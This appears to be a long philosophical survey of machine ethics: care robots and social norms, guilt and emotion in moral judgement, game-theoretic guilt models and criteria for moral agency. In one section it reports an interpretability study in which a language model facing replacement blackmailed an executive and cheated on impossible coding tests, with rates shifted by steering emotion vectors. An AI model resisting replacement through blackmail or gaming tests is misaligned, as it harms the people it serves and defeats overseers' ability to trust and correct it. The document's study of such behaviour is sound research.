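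The son also has expectations, and may have taken a job in another town because he trusted that someone would call him. But if his expectation is legitimate only because everyone shares it, the argument depends on relativism again. His reliance gives him a better claim to a warning than to a report. If the robot tells him on the first day that it will keep his mother's secrets, he can visit more often. The nurse cannot give such a warning, because the family would replace her. She deceives people who trust her, and that counts against what she does, though the mother trusts her as well.

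Predictability is valuable for similar reasons. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects the views of eight researchers, including the roboticist Alan Winfield. He wants an elderly person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. If it then consistently behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it. A robot that always tells a patient's son about missed medicine is predictable, but so is one that never does and explains this when asked. Predictability therefore favours the accepted norm mainly where there is no time to explain, as between strangers on a road. It gives a delivery robot a strong reason to keep to the usual side of the pavement, but a care robot that lives with the same family for years has only a weak reason of this kind to follow the accepted norm.

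### The record of lasting norms

A norm that has lasted for generations has at least not destroyed the society that follows it, and it may contain practical knowledge that nobody could now state. Conservatives since Edmund Burke have argued along these lines. The normative premise would be that machines ought to follow rules that serve people well, and a norm's age would be evidence that it does. Kim and colleagues object that a norm does not become valid by evolving. This is true, but evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Its strength depends on how much likelier good norms are to last than bad ones:

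*odds that N is good, given that it lasted = prior odds × P(lasts if good) / P(lasts if bad)*

If good norms are twice as likely to last as bad ones, learning that a norm has lasted raises even odds that it is good to two to one, a probability of 67%. The custom about sons, however, suits the people with the power to change it, so it would probably last whether or not it served the mothers. Its age then barely changes the odds that it treats them well. A rule's survival is better evidence if the people it burdens could easily drop it and don't.

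The record also comes from human carers, who forget things and go home at night. A rule such as "Tell the family if you notice anything" may be harmless for a nurse who visits for an hour a day but oppressive for a robot that watches all day.

This argument gives the nurse a reason to find out what an old custom might be protecting before she breaks it. Perhaps the sons pay for the treatment and would go into debt if nobody consulted them. That would be a reason to tell a son what the tablets cost, but not to let him decide whether his mother takes them.

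### Acceptable conduct or better conduct

In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) argue that machine ethics should aim only for behaviour that seems socially acceptable, which robots would learn partly through social rewards. They complain that much of the debate is about meeting the highest moral standards in dilemmas on which people themselves disagree. Their approach is sensible for most of what robots do. A robot can be taught not to interrupt without a theory of justice, and people will switch off a robot they find intolerable, however good its principles. But a norm is not justified just because the people giving the rewards find it acceptable. For example, if a care robot learns mostly from the praise and blame of sons, it will report every tablet their parents miss, even if the parents object.

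*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) adds reflection on one's own past actions and the observation of moral exemplars as further sources of learning, both inspired by Aristotle's ethics. Berberich and Diepold note that other people often react badly when we act immorally. People also react badly to the nurse, so a machine that learned only from reactions would learn that she was wrong. A machine that treated her as an exemplar would learn that she was right, but a community that blames her is unlikely to choose her as one.

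*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) argues for building moral machines "bottom-up", starting from the practices they will join, including the parts that have little to do with morality. Experienced nurses know things that no ethical theory contains, such as when a patient's refusal is really a complaint about cold tea. A practice can also supply standards for criticising its own customs. Nursing exists for the good of patients, so a nurse whose colleagues blame her can still claim to be a better nurse than they are. A robot could learn such standards only if its designers studied the purpose of nursing as well as what most nurses do.

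Susan and Michael Anderson want machines to behave better than people ordinarily do. "We can do better than model human behavior," Susan Anderson says in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons explain that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, whereas designers can build machines without this bias. Such machines might even serve as role models. This is a good reason not to copy human behaviour, but designers still need a source for better principles. The Andersons rely on agreement among ethicists, and would not let machines act on their own where ethicists disagree.

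The program that Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth* looks for contradictions between ethicists' verdicts rather than just counting their votes. For example, the ethicists might decide that a car should take control from a driver who is speeding for no apparent reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. If they had described both cases only by the car's speed and the driver's autonomy, and given both the same scores, the verdicts would contradict each other. They would then have to find a difference between the cases, in kind or degree, such as the danger to the passenger.

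Suppose ethicists from the community of sons used this program, and the community let fathers, but not mothers, decide for themselves. A father's refusal and a mother's would have the same scores but opposite verdicts. To remove the contradiction, the ethicists would have to enter the patient's sex as an ethically relevant feature. The program would allow this, but they would at least have to state their prejudice explicitly.

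A consensus of ethicists is still a form of social acceptance, but within a smaller group. Anderson and Anderson reply to relativists that ethicists agree about many cases, but a relativist would expect agreement among people with a similar education. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced professional ethicists' judgements as much as laypeople's. The nurse could at least change the robot's behaviour without persuading every ethicist, because if she persuaded some of them, the robot would have to stop acting on its own in such cases.

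Susan Anderson has since given public opinion a role in deciding how driverless cars should behave. She expects these cars to cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but thinks the public may not accept them without a say in what they do when someone is bound to die. She would therefore adopt the majority's view, probably society by society, and expects people to challenge and revise it as they do laws. Here the missing premise is a duty to cause the least harm, and public acceptance is a means to that end. A care company could similarly argue that sons will not buy a robot that keeps secrets, and that their mothers are better off with an indiscreet robot than with none. If true, this might justify selling the robot without making the custom just.

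### Principles that do not depend on acceptance

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, who make the is-ought charge, distinguish "mimetic" alignment, which imitates people, from "anchored" alignment, which also rests on ethical principles, in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Their later paper explains how an anchored system could still use data about people. A machine's plans have the form "in these circumstances, do this". For each plan, ethical principles yield a *test proposition* that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and observation helps establish whether it is.

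One of their principles is that I must be able to rationally believe that my reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted as I do. For example, a thief takes a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Shopkeepers can provide the facts needed to apply this test, such as how shops would respond to more theft.

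The robot's plan to tell sons about their mothers' refusals would still work if every robot did the same, because the robot can see the tablets on the tray. It would fail if the robot learned about refusals only from mothers who confided in it, since they would stop confiding. But the plan conflicts with a principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with another person's ethical plans without her informed consent. The mother plans to decide about her own treatment, and the robot would be helping her son to overrule her. Some mothers may want their sons to decide, and the robot does not wrong them by calling, but it has to ask each mother because the custom does not show that she consents. The nurse does not violate the son's autonomy by frustrating his plan to overrule his mother, because the principle does not protect unethical plans.

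This approach handles both cases well, but it depends on how its principles are justified. Kim and colleagues derive them from what it is to act for reasons, and acknowledge that their paper does not try to defend the tradition behind this derivation. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objected to a related family of arguments, arguing that someone could ask why she should care about being an agent in the required sense. If there is no answer, principles derived from the nature of action need a further premise, just as those derived from custom do.

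### Norms that each person has reason to accept

Contractualists base morality on what people can justify to each other. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A mother could reasonably reject a principle that lets others make the final decision about her treatment because she is a woman, so on this view the custom is unjustified even if no mother has ever complained.

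Gaus requires that each person have reason by her own standards to endorse a rule, which keeps his test closer to what actual people believe. The custom fails if even one mother lacks such a reason. But suppose every mother sincerely believed, after reflection, that sons should decide. The custom might then pass Gaus's test and still fail Scanlon's, which depends on the reasons that anyone in a mother's position would have. A sensible compromise is that a mother's endorsement can authorise the robot to call her own son but not anyone else's.

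Scanlon also gives actual acceptance a role. Sometimes people need a rule, and there are several that no one could reasonably reject. If a community has settled on one of these, he argues, it is wrong to break it merely for one's own convenience. He calls this the principle of established practices. For example, one nursing home might let staff discuss minor matters with a patient's husband unless she objects, while another requires her permission each time. If both rules respect the patient, a robot should follow the rule of the home where it works.

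The most defensible version of the missing premise is therefore that machines ought to follow the accepted norm where it is one of several that nobody could reasonably reject. This covers much everyday conduct, including manners and much of professional practice. It does not cover the sons' custom, and the nurse is not breaking that custom for her own convenience. The premise requires someone to judge which norms people could reasonably reject, and no survey of accepted norms can settle that.

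Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply a related idea to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. The mothers would take part in the negotiation, but a mother who depends on her son for her rent may agree to anything. Asking what she would accept without this pressure avoids the problem, but it replaces her actual agreement with somebody's theory of what she would agree to.

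Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, put more trust in existing institutions. Societies that disagree deeply still use courts, votes and public consultations to reach compromises that people respect as legitimate. As a first approximation, Cave and colleagues count a machine as ethically aligned if it adequately preserves the interests and values of the relevant stakeholders. The sons could decide by vote what the robot does, but the robot would still not adequately preserve their mothers' interests and values.

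### What realists, constructivists and relativists would conclude

These disagreements reflect different views of what makes a moral claim true. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Constructivists, who include many contractualists, think moral truth depends on what people would endorse under suitable conditions. Relativists think it depends on the norms of a particular society.

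| | Realist | Constructivist | Relativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of acceptance | Evidence that a norm is right, if people are good judges | Selects among norms that everyone has reason to accept | Makes a norm right in that society |
| Robot among the sons | Should not follow the custom if it is in fact wrong | Should not follow the custom if mothers have reason to reject it | Should tell the son, unless deeper local norms forbid it |
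| Nurse who keeps the secret | May be right even if nobody agrees | Breaks no justified norm | Acts wrongly, unless deeper local norms support her |

Constructivists disagree about the nurse. On Gaus's conditions, the custom creates no real duty, so she violates none. A confidentiality rule that nobody there follows creates no duty either, so she cannot yet demand that her colleagues keep secrets too. The robot would be free to keep quiet but would have no duty of social morality to do so. On Scanlon's account, the nurse, her colleagues and anyone who programs the robot could already have a duty to protect the mother's confidence.

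Realists find it hard in practice to know which norms are right. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen would give machines only limited moral freedom until people know the absolute moral truths. Alejandro Rosas, in the same paper, thinks the search for such truths is more likely to produce intolerance than consensus. He points out that few of us would dismiss human rights as a fiction, so we already have a minimal set of shared norms to give machines. Realists and constructivists could both start with those norms. But human rights conflict with the sons' custom, and each has people who accept it. If human rights should prevail, the reason cannot be just that more people accept them.

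### Moral change

Norms in medicine have changed, for example. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that 97% of doctors surveyed at a hospital in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell them. The surveys covered different hospitals, and doctors' preferences are not the same as a social norm, but the change is too large to dismiss. A machine whose principles were fixed to match the majority's practice in 1961 would have kept concealing cancer diagnoses from patients long after most doctors had stopped.

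A machine that followed the majority could also have slowed the change toward telling patients the truth. Suppose one doctor in ten tells patients the truth, and a patient sees five doctors chosen at random. The chance that at least one tells her is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That chance falls to 23% if such machines replace half the doctors, and to zero if they replace all of them. Reform often depends on such a minority, because other people can see what happens when someone breaks the norm. Here, other doctors could see how patients coped with the truth.

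Machines can also strengthen a norm. If every robot in the community calls the son, people will see the custom followed more consistently than before and may become more confident that others expect it. If a company later retrains its robots on local behaviour, that behaviour will partly reflect the influence of its own products.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, model norms as constraints that define acceptable conduct, within which a system pursues its values. They argue that norms need continual assessment because the constraints may exclude valuable conduct or become outdated. They also distinguish adapting to a norm from endorsing it. A nurse who follows a custom at work can still campaign against it in the evening, but a robot that only adapts reinforces the custom and does nothing to change it.

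Regular updates would keep a robot's principles from falling decades behind society's, but a robot that always follows the current majority will never be among the first to change. Making robots lead reform is riskier, because a company that can update a million robots overnight could end a good custom as quickly as a bad one. Berberich and Diepold hold that humans must ultimately define the moral standards for machines, and this danger is a good reason to agree.

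Designers can still keep a robot from obstructing human reformers. The robot can follow the local norm when several norms would be tolerable, and openly decline to help enforce a norm that burdens people who have good reason to reject it. In the case of the sons, it would tell the family on the first day that it does not report a competent patient's refusals, and it would not report the nurse either.

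## What emotion does in morality and whether machines need it

A nurse who keeps a mother's secret from her son may well feel both sympathy for the mother's distress and guilt about deceiving a family that trusts her. The sympathy helps her see what is at stake for the patient, and the guilt makes her suffer for breaking a rule that everyone around her accepts. As far as anyone knows, a robot that keeps the same secret feels neither emotion. Whether it needs them depends on whether something else can serve both functions.

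Guilt and sympathy can conflict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it, because he grew up among people who consider this theft. He decides to turn Jim in but can't, because he cares about him. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to argue that we should sometimes let sympathy correct our principles. The story also shows a risk of building guilt into a machine, since guilt can enforce bad norms as well as good ones.

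### Emotion in moral judgement

David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that we tell right from wrong by feeling. On his view, someone could know every fact about the woman who refuses her tablets and still have no motive to help her.

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements usually begin as quick intuitions, and that people reason mostly afterwards, to defend them to others. In his best-known interviews, people considered an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Many called it wrong, gave reasons that the story had ruled out, and kept their verdict when they ran out of reasons. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people did not believe the siblings would be unharmed, so some of them may have had a reason for their verdict.

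In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the dilemma involved direct personal harm, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, than when it involved flipping a switch. Greene proposed that a fast emotional response against the push competes with slower reasoning that favours saving more lives. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues supported this proposal with a study of six patients who had damage to a brain area important for social emotions. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of such pushes, but judged many other cases normally. Emotion therefore seems to affect some human judgements a great deal and others very little. These findings do not show which judgements are better, or that a machine would need emotions to reach them.

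### Guilt, shame and indignation

Guilt is about something a person has done, while shame is about the kind of person they are. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) gives the philosopher Richard Joyce's example of a person who feels guilty for having told a lie but ashamed of being a liar. Guilt tends to make people repair the damage, while shame makes them want to hide. Shame also depends more on being found out. Guilt can affect behavior in private, and even in advance, since people who expect to feel guilty may resist a temptation that nobody would discover.

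Indignation gives bystanders a motive to enforce norms. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, more than half the bystanders gave up some of their own money to punish a player who had shared unfairly with someone else. Guilt can change behaviour too. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au found in 2003 that making uncooperative players feel guilty led them to cooperate more in a repeated game.

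A robot with a fixed rule against revealing secrets has no temptation to resist, so it doesn't need guilt for that purpose. But guilt is also a signal to other people. A carer who is visibly upset about a mistake seems less likely to repeat it, and her patients may trust her again sooner. A rule that only prevents certain actions provides no such signal after something has gone wrong.

### Understanding pain without feeling it

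Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that gives to charity, keeps its promises and sometimes insults people. She argues that it is not a moral agent, because a being must know what pain is like to understand what it is to hurt someone. She also argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. If a zombie steps off a woman's foot when she says it is hurting her, Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason.

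She thinks algorithms are like zombies in this respect, and that their "values" are at most weighted items on a list. She rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents because she thinks only something sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain, can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a being could know a lot about pain without feeling it. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behavior. She thinks this knowledge is enough for the being to know its obligations. After all, we can understand why hurting an octopus is wrong even though we cannot imagine what the octopus feels.

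Véliz thinks people can sympathise with kinds of pain they have never felt, as long as they have some experience of pain to draw on. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks why a little experience should make so much difference, since having been sad does not mean that someone understands depression. This challenges Véliz's view, but a person who has felt some pain at least knows what kind of experience she is extrapolating from. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her view is partly speculative.

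They also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs need feelings to move us. Semler replies that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it feels like anything. Hume gives her some support, since he thought we know certain calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel.

Véliz's evidence includes psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. She thinks they cannot appreciate morality, but the research is less clear. Most people think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because of a rule. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others and found that the psychopaths tended to treat both acts as wrong whatever the rules, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues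 told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list people consider wrong regardless of the rules, so that the prisoners gained nothing by condemning everything. Those with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at picking out these acts, although some components of psychopathy predicted poorer performance.

Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problems with self-control and reasoning explain their failings. She also distinguishes *cognitive* empathy, working out what another person feels, from *affective* empathy, feeling it with them. Psychopaths are usually better at cognitive empathy. A machine with only cognitive empathy might resemble them, but it need not share their impulsiveness or selfish desires.

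Véliz also argues that a robot following rules would only be following a stand-in for morality. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add exceptions, but the robot would still be following rules. As Semler points out in reply to a similar argument, this is a problem with rules, not with the absence of feeling. By definition, a zombie would give the injection whenever a good nurse would. If a machine could do everything a sympathetic nurse does, its lack of feeling would not affect how it treated its patients, though it might affect whether we could hold it responsible. Véliz doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine.

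### Cool heads

Some researchers think machines would behave better without emotions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not cloud their decisions. Emotions also cause milder harm in care work, as when a tired nurse snaps at a demanding patient. Even guilt is biased, since people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders.

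A machine without emotions isn't necessarily impartial. It can learn the prejudices in its training data without feeling hostility, and a designer can program it to favour whoever pays. Emotions also restrain people. A soldier may refuse an order to shoot prisoners because the idea horrifies him, whereas an autonomous weapon without a rule against it would shoot them.

Arkin evidently saw the value of restraint, because in 2009 he and Patrick Ulam designed a substitute for guilt in military robots. A number rises whenever the robot wrongly uses lethal force, and once it passes a threshold the robot can no longer use such force. Arkin wanted to leave out the emotions that make soldiers dangerous but keep the caution that guilt produces. This is a sensible aim, but the design works only if someone, or the robot itself, recognises that an action was wrong.

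### Function, body and appearance

Arkin's design treats guilt as a mechanism, and Han and Pereira defend this approach in general in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*. They are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Just as the same program can run on very different computers, they think the same mental state could exist in a brain or a machine. They therefore model moral emotions as strategies in a game, without trying to reproduce people's bodily emotions.

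Defining emotions by their function makes them much easier to study, but guilt has several functions. It makes people notice that they have done wrong, discourages them from doing it again, prompts them to make amends and shows others that they are sorry. A mechanism might do only one of these. Arkin's guilt counter, for instance, stops a robot from shooting but doesn't make it apologise.

Christian Balkenius, Lola Cañamero and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a robot's morality should develop from the needs of its own body. The robot would start with internal values based on these needs, learn which events are good or bad for it, and extend this learning to other agents by watching and interacting with them. They thought these abilities could be a basis for robots that feel guilt, shame, pride and compassion. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a related proposal in 2019 for soft robots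 that have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits.

A robot built this way would have something at stake, which Véliz's algorithms lack. But needing to keep itself going would not make it care about anyone else. Many animals have bodies and needs but no morality, and a real need for power would only give Baum and colleagues' hospital robot another reason to leave its patient and recharge. The robot would still have to learn that people's needs count too, which is the difficult part for a robot of any design.

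In *Moral Appearances* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh argued that human morality already depends on appearances, because we have no direct access to other people's feelings and rely on how they look and behave. If robots could learn to appear to have the right emotions, that might be enough, in his view, to bring them into our social and moral world.

We can't look inside each other, but we usually treat appearances as evidence of what others feel. If a carer apologises in tears and her colleague later hears her laughing about it, he will stop trusting her. Economists such as Robert Frank have argued that displays of emotion are useful partly because they are hard to fake. A robot can easily produce a perfect apology, however often it repeats the offence. Whether that matters depends on what apologising demands of a person.

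### A model of guilt

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy the more successful ones. Each agent has a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one each time the agent does something it considers wrong. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can give up some of its payoff to lower the counter by one. This loss represents a sincere apology or self-punishment, and no one receives what the agent gives up. Some agents then also change their behaviour.

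Suppose two carers can do each other a favour every week for ten weeks. A favour costs the giver 1 point and is worth 2 points to the receiver. Each carer gains 1 point in a week when both help and nothing when neither does. If only one helps, she loses 1 point and the other gains 2. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing counts as a wrong. There are four main types of carer:

- A *helper* always helps.
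- An *unrepentant* carer never helps and never feels guilty.
- A *reformer* refuses in the first week, feels guilty at once, atones and helps from then on.
- A *false penitent* refuses every week and atones every time, but never changes.

Suppose a carer loses 1.1 points by atoning, one of the values Pereira and colleagues used. They compared two versions of the model. In the first, guilty carers atone whatever their partner does. In the second, carers feel guilty only if their partner has helped or has also atoned for refusing. The table shows each pair's total points over ten weeks.

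| Pair | Guilt regardless of partner | Guilt that depends on partner |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer and unrepentant | −10.1 and 18 | 0 and 0 |
| Two reformers | 7.9 each | 7.9 each |
| Two unrepentant carers | 0 each | 0 each |
| Reformer and false penitent | −10.1 and 7 | −10.1 and 7 |
| Two false penitents | −11 each | −11 each |

In the first version, a reformer who meets an unrepentant carer gives up 1.1 points to atone, then loses 1 point in each of the nine remaining weeks while her partner gains 2. An unrepentant carer does better than a reformer whichever of the two types she meets, so carers who copy the more successful type will stop feeling guilty. In the second version, a reformer refuses to help an unrepentant carer and loses nothing, while two reformers still earn 7.9 points each, so guilt can spread.

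The cost of atoning has to be neither too low nor too high. If it were only 0.5 points, a false penitent would earn 13 points from a reformer, more than the 8.5 that another reformer would earn. Cheap atonement therefore rewards people who apologise and carry on as before. If it cost 10 points, two reformers would end up with −1 each, and they would have done better never to feel guilty. Pereira and colleagues derive the general condition for reformers to have the advantage over both unrepentant carers and false penitents:

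*c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)*

Here *γ* is the number of points a player loses by atoning, *c* is the number lost by doing a favour, *b* is the number gained by receiving one and *Ω* is the number of rounds. The upper limit is what two reformers gain from helping each other after they have atoned, so guilt can be more painful in longer relationships. With the numbers above, *γ* must be between 1 and 9 points.

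These comparisons cover only two types at a time. Pereira and colleagues also modelled a population of 100 in which agents tended to copy more successful agents and occasionally switched strategy at random. In the second version, reformers were the most common type only when atoning meant losing roughly 1 to 1.5 points, or 1 to 5 points if a favour was worth four times the points given up to do it. In the first version, the unrepentant always dominated.

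The helpers make the range narrower than 1 to 9. When atoning has a cost of 1.1, a helper among reformers earns 8 points from each, more than the 7.9 that reformers earn from each other, because she has nothing to atone for. But helpers cannot defend themselves, and an unrepentant carer takes 20 points from each helper she meets. A higher cost of atoning makes it easier for helpers to replace reformers, and the unrepentant then replace the helpers.

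Agents can also tolerate several wrongs before they feel guilty. A reformer with a threshold of three refuses four times before she starts to help, which lowers the upper limit on the penalty from 9 to 6 points. A little tolerance delays cooperation but does not stop guilt from spreading.

Guilt that depends on the partner resembles Bicchieri's account of social norms, since the agent holds herself to a rule only if others do too. This is a good explanation of how guilt could spread, but not necessarily a good guide to when we should feel it. A nurse who neglects a rude patient should feel guilty even if he never apologises. The model also depends on a prior judgment about which acts are wrong. If "refusing" meant refusing to return escaped slaves, the same counter and threshold would punish Huckleberry Finn for not turning Jim in.

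It also does not follow that machines need this kind of guilt. A company can install unconditional guilt in every robot it sells, and the robots will not lose it by copying more selfish ones unless someone designs them to copy others. The result applies more directly to systems that learn from each other's success, or to markets where customers replace generous robots with ones that get more for their owners.

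### Guilt among neighbours

To feel guilty only towards the right people, an agent has to find out how others behave and whether they are sorry. Cimpeanu and colleagues added a payoff penalty for finding this out. They also let agents with *social* guilt, which depends on the partner, compete in one population with agents whose *non-social* guilt arises regardless of the partner.

If everyone interacts with everyone else, the population can cycle through three types of agent. Agents with non-social guilt replace those with social guilt because they don't spend effort watching their partners. Unrepentant agents then exploit the agents with non-social guilt and take over, so non-social guilt does not last. Social guilt can then spread again if watching takes little enough effort.

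Because people deal mostly with a limited number of others, Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid where each interacted with four neighbours, and 1,000 agents on a network where a few had very many connections. On the grid, social guilt dominated when atoning took about 1 to 8 points, a favour gave its recipient twice what the giver lost, and watching partners took few or no points. On the network, non-social guilt became common too, but only when the recipient gained four times what the giver lost. Guilty agents formed clusters and mostly met each other or helpers, which partly protected them from unrepentant agents.

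Guilt doesn't fully explain the result, because clusters also protect agents who simply help. On the grid, when a favour gave the recipient four times what the helper gave up, helpers dominated over a wide range of conditions. The agents also never made mistakes, whereas much human guilt is about things people did not mean to do. Related models of apology and commitment allow for mistakes.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

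Large language models learn to predict text written by people who felt guilt and fear, though nobody programmed either emotion into them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each step, as it processed the stories. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was a vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

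The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" pattern was much stronger when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same. This resembles the first job of emotion, picking out what matters in a situation. The researchers also found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotions and those of the other person in the conversation. Keeping track of another person's emotions is at least part of cognitive empathy.

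To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model worked. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model played a company's email assistant. It learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. With the patterns unaltered, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials.

| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail rate |
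|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Each change was only 5% of the usual size of the activations. In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed impossible tests. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In one example with the pattern increased, the model cheated without any obvious sign of emotion in its text. A machine's words can therefore be a poor guide to the states that influence its actions, which is a problem for Coeckelbergh's reliance on appearances.

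These results partly support the case for staying calm, since calm reduced both blackmail and cheating. But weakening the "nervous" pattern increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Kindness could also do harm, since increasing the "loving" pattern led the model to encourage a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. An engineer who wanted a well-behaved machine would need to know which emotions to reduce and when, as a good teacher does with children.

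The study supports Han and Pereira's view that a machine can have something that serves some of the functions of an emotion. It also shows that a machine without a body can acquire this by learning from text. The findings do not rebut Véliz's argument, because the researchers did not study whether the model feels anything, and they stress that these "functional emotions" do not imply that it does. The same method could probably find patterns for hunger or tiredness, which nobody would take as evidence that the model was hungry or tired.

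The patterns also differ from lasting moods because they mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage. The model uses the same patterns for a user, a character in a story and itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern that recorded how the assistant felt throughout a conversation, though the model can use earlier text to work out what emotion fits. In the model of guilt, the counter keeps its value until the agent atones, whereas a language model has the transcript instead. Unless its developers give it some memory of past conversations, it starts each new one with no record of any earlier wrongdoing.

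## Moral agency and being held to account

Suppose the care robot promises to keep the woman's missed dose secret and then tells her daughter. If a nurse did this, the woman could demand an explanation, and the nurse would owe her one. If a robot could ever owe her one too, then machines can take part in social morality; otherwise they can only conform to it. Some philosophers list the capacities that a moral agent needs, such as consciousness, free choice or the ability to act for reasons, and check whether a machine has them. Others start from the practice of holding people responsible and ask what place a machine could have in it.

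### Which capacities make a moral agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask for the least. They defend a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, emotions or thoughts. It has to meet three conditions, and its actions must be able to cause good or harm:

1. It responds to its surroundings and acts on them (interactivity).
2. It can change its own state without an outside stimulus (autonomy).
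3. It can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. The woman's family sees the robot learn when she likes to be reminded, so at their level it is adaptable. An engineer who can read the program may see a fixed learning procedure processing new data, so at that level the robot is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept this relativity. They also define an agent as good if all its actions respect a threshold on what the observer can measure, and evil if any action violates it.

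This account lets people identify a machine as the source of a wrong, and then repair or remove it, without first settling whether it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders do not think we should blame the machine. But under their account, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits and one night lets an old woman's bedroom freeze would also be an evil moral agent. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* objects that such theories give agency a new and thinner meaning without showing why anyone should adopt it. The new meaning is useful for tracing harm to its source, but it does little to explain participation, because nobody can argue with a thermostat about where its threshold should be.

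The philosopher Deborah Johnson proposed much stricter conditions for moral agency in 2006, which *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) summarizes. An agent's beliefs, desires and other mental states must together form a reason for acting, and they must directly cause what its body does. Johnson thinks computers have no such states. In her view, any purposes they have come from their designers, and they remain products of human decisions however independently they behave.

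One reply is that children are products of human decisions too. Their parents supply their genes and much of their upbringing, so a test that excludes machines because somebody made them would also exclude people. This is a good reply to an argument from origins, but the manufacturer's continuing control over a robot is a better reason to doubt that the robot is a moral agent. Parents lose that control. A grown woman can reject what her parents taught her, and they cannot quickly reverse this, whereas a manufacturer can change a robot by sending it an update.

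Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Dogs, he points out, act but cannot deliberate about reasons. He thinks moral agency requires consciousness but does not rule machines out, since he expects a sufficiently sophisticated one could be conscious. His condition about free choice is hard to apply to anyone. Behdadi and Munthe complain that people who discuss it in connection with machines mostly assume that humans have free will, without addressing the long dispute about what free will is and whether it could exist in a deterministic world.

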